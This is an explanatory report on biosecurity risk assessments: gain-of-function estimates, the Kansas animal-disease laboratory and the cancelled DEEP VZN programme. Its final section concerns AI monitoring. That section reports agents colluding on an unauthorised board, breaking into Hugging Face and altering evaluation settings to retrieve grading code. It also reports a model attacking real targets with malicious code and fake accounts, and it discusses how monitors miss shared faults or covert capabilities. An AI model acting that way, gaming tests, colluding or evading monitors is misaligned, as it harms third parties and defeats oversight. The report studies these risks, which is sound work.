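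In September 2026, DHS opened a prize contest for AI algorithms that find known and unknown threats in environmental sequencing data, and by November it had chosen eight finalists (Newsroom America, *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists*, 2026). These are early proposals without a record of alarms in use. A DHS official quoted in Wilkinson's *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026) says that boxes in the New York subway each usually hold about 16 detection technologies under test. Such trials can measure how often pollen or brake dust sets off a sensor, but not how a city would respond to an alarm. To learn that, DHS would need to run exercises with local officials, preferably including some with false alarms.

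### Privacy and the misuse of health data

Some forms of biosurveillance do harm even when they raise no alarm, because they collect information about people. The harm depends largely on how closely the data can identify someone. Sewage may reveal a good deal about individual residents when it comes from a single building, but almost nothing when it comes from a whole city. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in one dormitory's wastewater, tested 311 people and found two infected students without symptoms. This helped control the disease, but a landlord or employer could test a building's sewage for drugs in the same way. Metagenomic sequencing also reads any human DNA in the sample, so laboratories need to delete those sequences or restrict access to them.

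Governments may also find new uses for data they collected in an emergency. Singapore promised users of its TraceTogether app that it would use their data only to trace contacts of people with COVID-19. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then restricted police use to serious crimes. The promise had persuaded people to take part, and breaking it may make them less willing to believe similar promises in future.

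Loss of privacy can also make the detector worse, because if people are afraid to be tested, it finds fewer infections. After an outbreak in Seoul's nightlife district in May 2020, South Korean media reported that an infected man had visited gay clubs. Many people who had been there feared that a test would expose them to their families and employers, so the city began to offer anonymous tests. An analyst who counts lost privacy only as a harm to subtract at the end would miss the effect on detection.

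## Risk assessments of pathogen research done for defence

Sewage tests and air samplers can detect an outbreak only after it has begun. Some researchers have tried to act earlier by collecting unknown viruses from wild animals, or by altering known ones in a laboratory to learn which changes would make them more dangerous to people. Health officials could then look for those viruses and changes in nature and prepare vaccines. But a researcher who catches one of the viruses could start the kind of pandemic the work aims to prevent. Attempts to quantify that danger are among the most detailed comparisons of a defence with the threat it is meant to stop.

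The argument over gain-of-function research began with H5N1 bird flu, which rarely passes between people but has killed about 60% of known patients. In 2012 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin published experiments of this kind, which produced versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, animals that catch flu much as people do. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, recounts that supporters expected the research to improve surveillance and vaccines, while critics feared that an escape or deliberate misuse might kill millions. After accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 at government laboratories, in October 2014 the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals.

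### Estimates 40 million times apart

Two months later, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) gave a rough estimate of the risk. American laboratories that handled dangerous microbes had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic, which gives each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting one each year.

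They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did this work. They put the death toll of the smallest pandemic at 2 million, but this is probably a slip. Their inputs imply about 17 million, which also fits the expected toll of 2,000.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same accident records and concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. The table breaks down the difference between his figure and Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

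| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None of the reported infections involved a virus | 4 | Accident records, counting one infection instead of four |
| Only ten people have access to his laboratory | 3.4 | Accident records, which average 34 people per laboratory |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Workers are vaccinated | 2.9 | Vaccine studies in the general population |
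| Workers take antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Drug studies |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some support from studies |
| Exposed workers go into quarantine | 100 | They meet one person instead of about a hundred |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |

Together these factors divide the risk by about 40 million. The four that rest on accident records or measured effectiveness account for a factor of only about 200, and the remaining factor of about 200,000 comes from four round numbers.

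In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) objected to nearly every row. If no viral infections occur in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, which is hardly lower than their original figure. Laboratories in other countries had reported viral infections, and many infections probably go unreported. They considered the factor of 10 arbitrary. Many workers in the accident records had already received vaccines and prompt treatment, so dividing by the benefit of those protections counted it twice. They estimated from clinical studies that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred times.

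Their best objection is that safeguards may not fail independently. In three recent accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory believing it was harmless. Sealed cabinets and vaccinated colleagues can't protect somebody in another building who doesn't know that a sample is infectious. Suppose only one infection in a hundred happens this way, and Fouchier's precautions work perfectly against all the others. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate, the laboratory would still have a 1 in a million chance of starting a pandemic each year, about 33,000 times Fouchier's figure.

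Fouchier's last factor also weakens his own case for the research. If adapting to ferrets makes a virus less dangerous to people, an escape would do less harm, but the experiments would also be a poorer guide to which wild viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that one ferret experiment in four produces a virus that is dangerous to humans. The risk would then fall to a quarter, a modest reduction, but health officials who rely on the experiments would be focusing on the wrong virus three times out of four.

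Neither estimate describes laboratories in general well. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied an average accident rate to laboratories that, as they acknowledged, may be much safer than average. Fouchier described a single well-equipped laboratory, and his method multiplies eight favourable factors, which assumes that no single event could defeat several of them at once.

### Gryphon's accident models

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which was reviewing policy on gain-of-function (GOF) research, hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific in March 2015 to study the research's risks and benefits. The contract was worth $1.1 million and the report was 1,001 pages long, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

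Gryphon chose research on unmodified viruses as its baseline. This isolates the risk that the alterations add, since laboratories would study ordinary influenza anyway. Casagrande (2015), who led the work, planned in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* to vary the virus, containment and location to see which mattered most.

The accident assessment had three stages. Gryphon first used fault trees to estimate how often mistakes and equipment failures would infect someone. The mistakes included overfilling a tube and slipping with scissors while dissecting an animal. Gryphon interviewed researchers to learn how often they did each task and how much virus they handled. It then modelled the early spread as a branching process, in which each infected person passes the virus to a random number of others. Many infect nobody, so most small outbreaks die out, especially if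 health officials isolate the first patients. For outbreaks that escaped local control, Gryphon used a model that tracks how many people in each region are susceptible, incubating the disease, infectious or recovered.

The risk is the product of the three results. For seasonal flu, about 2% of laboratory infections would start a local outbreak and about 20% of those outbreaks would become a pandemic, so the chance that an infection leads to a pandemic is about 0.4%.

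In a second presentation, also called *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) gave the accident rates only relative to those for seasonal flu.

| Virus | Biosafety level | Relative chance of a laboratory infection | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu | 2 | 1 | By definition |
| Pandemic flu | 3 | 0.10 | 0.07–0.15 |
| Bird flu | 3 | 0.43, mostly infections of wild birds | 0.21–0.90 |
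| SARS | 3 | 0.03 | 0.02–0.04 |
| MERS | 3 | 0.01 | 0.006–0.02 |

Workers are less likely to catch the more dangerous viruses because they take more precautions when handling them, including extra respiratory protection. Gryphon found that handling altered seasonal flu at biosafety level 3 instead of level 2 might cancel out the added risk.

Most alterations added less risk than one would expect from the public argument. Gryphon concluded that a flu virus would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain if it spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected. Every other combination of traits was less dangerous overall than the natural 1918 virus. The only change that added to the risk from bird flu was making it more transmissible between people, because the wild virus could not sustain a pandemic.

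Gryphon also judged that SARS and MERS had a minimal chance of causing a pandemic in their natural form, because they spread poorly and health officials could contain them. Four years later a different coronavirus caused the COVID-19 pandemic. This shows how little researchers can learn about related viruses from a model based on two known ones, though it doesn't refute the finding about SARS and MERS.

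NIH had also asked for absolute risks. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that Gryphon could not supply them because nobody had recorded how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Human error mattered most, since a person was about thirty times more likely to respond wrongly to a ventilation fan's alarm than the fan was to fail. Gryphon found only one source of error rates measured in biological laboratories and borrowed most of the others from aerospace and nuclear power. There was no complete record of laboratory accidents in the United States, and the number of high-containment laboratories in the country was unknown.

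Ritterson and Casagrande estimate that $5 million a year, about a thousandth of the budget of NIH's infectious disease institute, would do much to fill these gaps. They say that without absolute numbers, the policy debate kept returning to the unanswered question of how much risk was acceptable.

### Theft compared with accidents

Gryphon could not estimate how often someone would steal a virus, so it calculated how often a theft would have to occur to match the risk from accidents. If the thief secretly infected a member of the public, one theft every 50 to 200 years would match that risk. This is a break-even calculation, like the smallpox thresholds.

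The threshold is so low because a secret infection is much more dangerous than a laboratory accident. Laboratories monitor their workers' health and isolate anyone who may be infected, but a stranger infected on a train would keep meeting people. Casagrande concluded from the history of such thefts that security deserves as much attention as accidental infection.

Gryphon assessed the misuse of published results separately. It found little remaining risk for influenza, because scientists had already published methods for most of the dangerous traits, and more risk for coronaviruses, because they had not. Comparing new results with what has already been published is the right way to decide whether to fund the next experiment. Over a whole research programme, though, this comparison understates the risk, because each publication lowers the measured risk of later ones.

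### How Gryphon assessed the benefits

Gryphon collected the published arguments for and against the research, contacted the people who made them, and interviewed specialists in vaccines, drugs and surveillance. For each type of experiment, it asked what gap in knowledge or medicine the work would fill and whether safer research could fill it. It described the answers in words rather than numbers because the benefits had not yet occurred and nobody could measure them.

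| Flu experiment | Added risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Making viruses grow better for vaccine production | More laboratory infections | The only way to improve production in the near term |
| Testing whether viruses can evade new drugs | More deaths in rich countries that stockpile drugs | Essential for developing and licensing the drugs |
| Making bird flu spread between mammals | Much higher pandemic risk | Helps to rank wild viruses, though other data contribute more |

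The table supports a rough ranking, in which the experiments that started the controversy add the most risk and have the weakest case for being irreplaceable. But Gryphon expressed the risks as multiples of other risks and described the benefits in words such as "critical", so nobody could subtract one from the other as Wiener's rule requires.

NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis from Selgelid to inform the recommendations of the government's biosecurity advisers, NSABB (2016). Selgelid proposed eight considerations, including the importance of the research question, the availability of safer methods and whether the people at risk would share the benefits. They place an experiment on a spectrum from most to least acceptable, with no line between permitted and forbidden. This makes the value judgements visible, but two reviewers could agree on every consideration and still disagree about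 whether to fund the work.

Lipsitch and Inglesby had suggested a stricter test in 2014, which counts only the benefit these experiments provide beyond what the same money could achieve in other flu research, vaccine development or surveillance. They doubted that this benefit was large. No one has ever identified a pandemic flu strain before it caused a pandemic, and the 2009 virus lacked a mutation that officials now treat as a warning sign. CDC scientists disagreed with Lipsitch and Inglesby about the value of such signs, and had sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that matched those in the ferret experiments. This shows that officials used the results, but not that the results improved their decisions.

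### Klotz's calculation

Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, used Gryphon's relative figures to estimate a number of deaths. Gryphon had found no reports of infections at about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years, but considered what would follow if three had gone unreported. Klotz also used three, though he thought it was too few because a worker with mild flu would probably assume they had caught it from someone outside the laboratory.

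Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is a rate of 0.15% a year. Klotz multiplied this by 0.03, the relative rate for a SARS laboratory, and by the 0.4% chance that an infection causes a pandemic. This gives each laboratory about a 1 in 5.6 million chance of causing a pandemic each year. A pandemic that infected a quarter of humanity and killed 5% of those infected would kill about 90 million people, so the expected toll is 16.4 deaths per laboratory-year.

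Klotz added that the true figure might be 50 times higher, or 820 deaths, because an infected worker could start a pandemic directly, making Gryphon's 2% factor unnecessary. That correction is probably too large. If the 2% reflects how laboratories monitor and isolate their workers, removing it leaves a real protection out of the estimate.

He also criticised Gryphon for expressing risks as the average time between disasters, which can make them sound small. On his figures, ten laboratories would cause a pandemic about once in 556,000 years. If that pandemic killed 90 million people, the average would be about 160 deaths a year, or 16 per laboratory. He noted that no ethics board would approve a medical study expected to kill 16 people a year, and called for a ban on making these viruses.

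An ethics board would also ask what the study might achieve. Suppose that a natural flu pandemic occurs every 30 years and kills 3 million people, an average of 100,000 a year. The table shows what share of those deaths one laboratory's work would have to prevent to offset the deaths it is expected to cause.

| Estimate | Expected deaths per laboratory-year | Share of natural pandemic deaths the work must prevent |
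|---|---|---|
| Fouchier, if an escape killed 1.4 billion people | 0.04 | 0.00004% |
| Klotz, with Gryphon's figures | 16.4 | 0.016% |
| Klotz, without the 2% step | 820 | 0.8% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 2,000 | 2% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 1.4 million | Impossible |

Almost any benefit would justify the research if Fouchier's estimate of the risk is right, but no benefit could if Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate is right. For estimates between these two, the decision depends on a benefit that nobody has measured. If twenty laboratories did the work and the risk was at the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, they would together have to prevent 40% of all deaths from natural flu pandemics to justify the risk, which seems unachievable. On Klotz's lower figure, they would have to prevent only about 0.3%.

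Gryphon's work didn't settle which row is right, because readers could derive very different risks from it. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses it to estimate a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from American research. Klotz's figures for ten laboratories give about 0.0002%. Some of that gap arises because the two estimates cover different ranges of research.

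### The animal disease laboratory in Kansas

The same difficulty had already arisen with the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, a laboratory that DHS planned to build in Manhattan, Kansas, to replace an ageing one on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. It would study foot-and-mouth disease and other infections that threaten American livestock. Foot-and-mouth disease rarely affects people, but it spreads fast among cattle and can shut down a country's meat exports.

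Congress barred DHS from spending construction money until the National Research Council had reviewed an assessment of the risk. The 2010 assessment put the chance that the virus would escape and cause an outbreak at 70% over the laboratory's 50-year life. The updated assessment of 2012 put the chance of an accidental release at 0.11%. The estimated yearly risk fell from about 1 in 40 to 1 in 46,000.

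KMAN's *NBAF assessment* (2012) reported that DHS credited changes in the design. The architects had finished about 65% of the detailed plans by then, and the analysts had also changed their methods. The most likely causes of a release were contaminated objects and workers without breathing protection in 2010, but earthquakes and tornadoes in 2012. The analysts considered earthquakes and tornadoes about 20 times more likely to release the virus than everyday operations. By that estimate, ordinary mistakes and breakdowns would release it about once in a million years.

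The National Research Council found that claim hard to believe in its *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012). The better design might explain some of the improvement, but the analysts had assumed, with little justification, that workers would make several times fewer mistakes than similar workers elsewhere. They had also treated failures as independent and underestimated how much virus would be available to escape. If three numbers that are multiplied together are each ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low, which is roughly the size of the whole change since 2010.

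The Council also found that the analysts had overstated some dangers. Their estimate of the earthquake danger was too high, perhaps by a factor of 20, and they had assumed that any wind above a certain speed would release all the exposed virus, even though the building was designed to withstand tornadoes. On the other hand, they had assumed that by 2020 the country would have vaccines and emergency plans that did not yet exist. The Council called the assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects", though it thought the building's design appeared sound.

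The National Research Council had also rejected the 2010 assessment. It concluded that flawed methods and assumptions had led DHS to underestimate both the risk of an escape, which DHS put at 70%, and the economic cost. Its reviewers accepted that airborne virus drifting away from the site mattered less than cattle nearby, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment*.

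Experience elsewhere supports the reviewers' doubts about the once-in-a-million-years figure. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms.

Neither assessment estimated how many outbreaks the laboratory's research would prevent or shorten, and both excluded deliberate attacks. The laboratory on Plum Island was already doing similar work, so the useful comparison was between that old island laboratory and a modern one among cattle farms. According to KCUR, the committee's chair, Greg Baecher, said that whether the new laboratory was safe enough to build was a political decision. The government built it and opened it in 2023.

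### The end of DEEP VZN

Searching for viruses in nature has a similar balance of risks. In October 2021 the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme to find animal viruses that might infect people. It followed PREDICT, which had run for a decade. USAID planned to start in 12 countries and train local staff to collect and study samples safely.

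Two White House officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised USAID to shut the programme down that December, according to The BMJ. They and other critics feared that it could accidentally start a pandemic. Field workers handle animals that may carry unknown viruses, and laboratories then store and study the viruses they find. But people who hunt or farm near the same animals are exposed anyway, so fieldwork adds risk only through the extra contact it involves.

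Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, was more concerned about what USAID would publish. *The pandemic threat of DEEP VZN*, a set of notes on an interview with him, summarises his argument that identifying dangerous viruses and releasing their genomes would give anyone with the right skills a blueprint for making them. A genome can't be withdrawn once others have copied it. Esvelt estimated that tens of thousands of people could build a virus from its genome. If 20,000 people could do it and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, someone would try about once every 50 years. The one-in-a-million figure is invented to show how small individual risks add up.

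In a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2023), a senator acknowledged that DEEP VZN had stricter safeguards than PREDICT but doubted that USAID could control its partners closely enough. Senator James Risch held back the program's funding and said in *Risch on Termination of Virus Hunting Program* that the risks "far outweigh the benefits".

USAID told Senate staff in July 2023 that it was ending the programme, citing "the relative risks and impact of our programming". It had allocated about 10% of the money and had not yet approved any field work, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*. There is therefore no record of accidents or discoveries for judging the decision.

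Most of the risk that Esvelt described comes from the programme's work identifying and publishing the viruses best able to infect people. Training local staff to recognise outbreaks adds little danger and would help against any disease. USAID could have considered keeping the training and dropping the rest, just as the hospitals considered an agent that only makes recommendations.

### American policy since July 2026

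The government ended its funding pause in 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest experiments. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", and on 28 July 2026 the administration announced a permanent replacement, the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research. *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026) reports that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called it the first explicit federal prohibition of such work.

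The policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. According to a Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), these include making a microbe more transmissible or better at evading the immune system, and recreating extinct microbes such as the 1918 flu virus. The ban also covers mirror life, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Immune systems might fail to recognise these microbes.

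Researchers must identify any other work that might produce a seriously harmful organism and assess its risks and benefits before applying for funding. An independent board, rather than the funding agency, will review any work that might fall under the ban. Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for new federal life science grants for up to five years. The policy gave agencies 120 days, until late November 2026, to issue detailed guidance. It does not cover privately funded research, which the administration would need a new law to control.

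The government no longer weighs risks against benefits case by case for the seven banned categories. This is arguably reasonable when competent scientists disagree about the risk by a factor of 40 million and an escaped virus would harm people who never agreed to that risk. A ban is also easier to enforce than a requirement that laboratories insure against the harm they might cause. But it gives up any benefits of the experiments, so it works best if the categories are narrow and clear.

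Scientists have doubts about the new policy on pathogen research. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, said it could prove too permissive or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage infectious disease research. Earlier rules concentrated on microbes that might cause a pandemic, while the new policy appears to cover every pathogen. Huxiu reports that forty projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Gryphon had found that a far narrower group of experiments than the policy appears to cover could create a flu virus more dangerous than any in nature.

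## Using AI to police other AI

There are three ways to use AI as a defence against other AI. AI developers switch off a model's safeguards to test whether it will attack a computer network, much as flu researchers made dangerous viruses to learn how to recognise them. Developers also run AI monitors, which watch their models at work. The third use, sending an AI to find and remove another AI that has escaped human control, has only been proposed.

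When one AI polices another, both often come from the same developer, so they may have the same faults. This is less of a worry when an AI agent protects a hospital from human criminals.

### More than people can read

AI models produce far more work than people can check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts, which record what the company's models read, wrote and did, to find out whether models under test had reached the open internet and attacked anyone. A first scan for signs such as web addresses picked out 9.2 million transcripts, and Anthropic's model, Claude, reviewed those. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take one person about 380 years of full-time work.

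People are also slow. An agent can run a harmful command in seconds, so a reviewer who reads the transcript the next morning can only help repair the damage. Tests need machines because rare behavior takes many runs to find. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of a thousand, a developer has to run the test about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The search also shows how low the base rate can be, as it found four incidents in 481 million transcripts. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the transcripts it reviewed, Anthropic's staff would have had to sort through 9,200 false alarms to find those four.

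The search found all four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. That is some evidence that the method works, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the gap in August 2026 while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

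### When defence and threat share a fault

A monitor prevents harm only when the AI it watches misbehaves, so the comparison should use its accuracy in those cases. Developers can't measure that accuracy directly. Instead, they test the monitor on examples of misbehaviour that they wrote or provoked themselves. These examples may not represent the faults developers don't know about, which are the most worrying.

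Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the misbehaviour in its developer's tests, and that the same training produced both the monitor and the model it watches. If that training has left a hidden fault in the model, there is perhaps an 80% chance that the monitor has the fault too, and a monitor with the fault might catch only 10% of the harm that results. When the model has the fault, the monitor's catch rate is then

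20% × 95% + 80% × 10% = 27%.

A monitor from another developer that did not share the fault would be more than twice as effective when needed, even if it caught only 70% of misbehaviour in the tests. These invented figures illustrate how comparing test scores can lead a developer to choose the wrong monitor.

Besides sharing training, the two systems may read the same misleading text, so an outsider who deceives one also deceives the other. Their designers may also share an assumption. If nobody at the company has thought of a certain kind of sabotage, nobody will have trained the model against it or told the monitor to look for it.

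However, a monitor that shares an origin with the agent it watches won't necessarily fail in the same way, because it has different instructions, sees the work from outside and has no task of its own to finish. A developer can also use barriers that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as a test network with no outside connection or a rule that a person must approve changes to important code, though people sometimes set these up wrongly.

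### The safeguards in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt to show that monitors reduce a catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the company published the report on 14 August and that it covers the period to 15 July. The report's longest argument concerns misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could help cause a catastrophe, such as deliberately doing poor work on safety research, planting weaknesses in code for a later model to use, or copying itself onto outside computers.

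Anthropic uses AI monitors to review transcripts of internal work afterwards. It also has safeguards that can prevent an action, including isolated computing environments, code review and classifiers, which are models that label actions as permitted or forbidden. Anthropic credits both kinds of safeguard with reducing risk more for some kinds of misalignment than for others.

| Kind of misalignment | How Anthropic judges the danger | Chance that safeguards prevent a catastrophe |
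|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, appears only in some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, affects nearly everything the model does | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

In the last row, where the danger would be greatest, the argument relies least on the safeguards and depends instead on the misalignment being very unlikely in the first place.

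For harm that staff could still reverse, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to make many attempts. Many of those would happen where monitors could detect them, the monitors would probably detect at least one, and staff would then stop the rest. Suppose the model makes ten attempts, each with a 50% chance of being monitored, and the monitor detects half of the attempts it covers. Each attempt would have a 75% chance of going undetected, so all ten would go undetected about 6% of the time.

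This reasoning works if the monitor's misses are random. Suppose instead there is a 20% chance that the monitor has a blind spot for this kind of act. The chance that all ten attempts pass unnoticed then rises to about 25%, and it would still be 20% after a thousand attempts. The four steps also offer little protection against irreversible acts, because the model needs to succeed only once. Anthropic addresses such acts in a separate argument and thinks it would probably prevent a catastrophe in those cases too.

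Much of the rest depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deceive or get round the checks on their behaviour. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe hidden misalignment, but this is reassuring only if a misaligned model could not have hidden its misalignment. Anthropic says the claim about covert capabilities could be wrong if the models are better at hiding or recognise tests more often than it believes, or if their abilities change suddenly as it builds larger models.

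Anthropic also argues that its earlier models behaved acceptably and that it trained the new ones in similar ways, which is a fair reason to expect similar behaviour. But the more alike the models are, the less independent a monitor built from one of them will be, and the harder it will be to catch a fault they share. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is useful for finding errors in the reasoning but is hardly independent evidence on whether Claude is safe.

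A monitor also helps only when it is running. Anthropic disclosed that over eleven months it ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points to another disclosure, about agents that had access to sensitive resources and ran without monitoring or restrictions (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Neither episode seems to have led to a catastrophe. But even a filter that catches 99% of dangerous requests catches none that never pass through it, so an estimate of a monitor's benefit should multiply its accuracy by the share of the work it covers.

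Anthropic's overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Low risk for the wrong reason

METR's reviewers agreed with that rating, but mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a low risk of catastrophe as their best guess, and attributed it much less to the safeguards or to alignment training, which is meant to give models acceptable aims. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public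 evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

Estimates of the monitors' value depend a good deal on why the risk is low, which is disputed. The table gives two invented explanations for the same yearly risk of 1 in 10,000.

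| | Monitors keep the risk low | Limited abilities keep the risk low |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without monitors | 100 in 10,000 | 1.25 in 10,000 |
| Share of the risk that monitors avert | 99% | 20% |
| Risk with monitors | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk that monitors prevent | 99 in 10,000 | 0.25 in 10,000 |
| Risk with monitors, once a more capable model raises the unmonitored risk to 100 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 80 in 10,000 |

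The company is equally safe today in both columns, but the monitors prevent about 400 times as much risk in the first. In the second, the company wouldn't find out how little its monitors did until it had built a more capable model. METR's view is closer to the second column, so the monitors should get very little credit for a year without a catastrophe.

The models' limits may also not offer protection for long. METR later reviewed a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research beyond anyone's control, with much wider access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

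None of this means that developers should do without monitors. A monitor that only reads transcripts cannot crash a hospital, and the people who run it learn how agents misbehave while the stakes are still fairly low. The main countervailing risk is complacency. A developer that trusts its monitors may give agents more access, or let them work longer without a person checking. If the monitors avert a share *a* of the harm, the company ends up worse off than it would be without them once this extra freedom multiplies the risk by more than

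1 / (1 − a).

Monitors that avert 99% of the harm let a company increase its agents' exposure a hundredfold without raising the expected harm, while monitors that avert 20% allow an increase of only a quarter. A company that doubled its agents' exposure because it had installed the weaker monitors would be more likely to cause a catastrophe than if it had installed none and left exposure unchanged.

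OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people or other models try to draw out bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that each method has limits, so it matters whether they miss the same things.

### Tests that reached real targets

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

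According to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It also undermined the purpose of the test, because a score means little when the agents can alter how the test runs.

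The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar failure the same month while testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

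AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did for such tests, and had run the model without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its public models. Testers switch safeguards off to find out what a model could do if somebody removed or got round them, because they learn little about that from a model that refuses every request. But the test then lacks a layer of defence that ordinary users have.

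In Anthropic's own four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the open internet. The tests also ran without the usual safeguards.

Such an incident requires a model willing to attack, an open connection and missing safeguards, all at once. Developers and critics disagree about which to stress. According to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic wrote to Congress that the faulty set-up explained its incidents better than any misaligned goals did, and later retreated from that position. The faulty set-up explains how Claude reached real systems, but not why the model exceeded its task in a fifth of the AISI runs, where the connection was intentional.

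### What the incidents revealed

AISI later replayed the scenario to find out why the model had behaved as it did, and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when AISI asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful.

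This is moderately encouraging for AI monitoring. The model could apparently recognise the harm while causing it, so a second copy assigned only to judge the first might have raised an alarm. A monitor relies mostly on knowledge, and the model failed more in how it acted than in what it knew.

The break-in at Hugging Face suggests the opposite. More than half of the agents that had communicated joined an attack that none of their instructions called for. Monitors have different instructions and no score to improve, so they would not necessarily join at the same rate. But agents could influence a monitor that can exchange messages with them. After the attack, Anthropic became less confident in its argument that large-scale misalignment would not appear unless someone had deliberately trained a model to have it.

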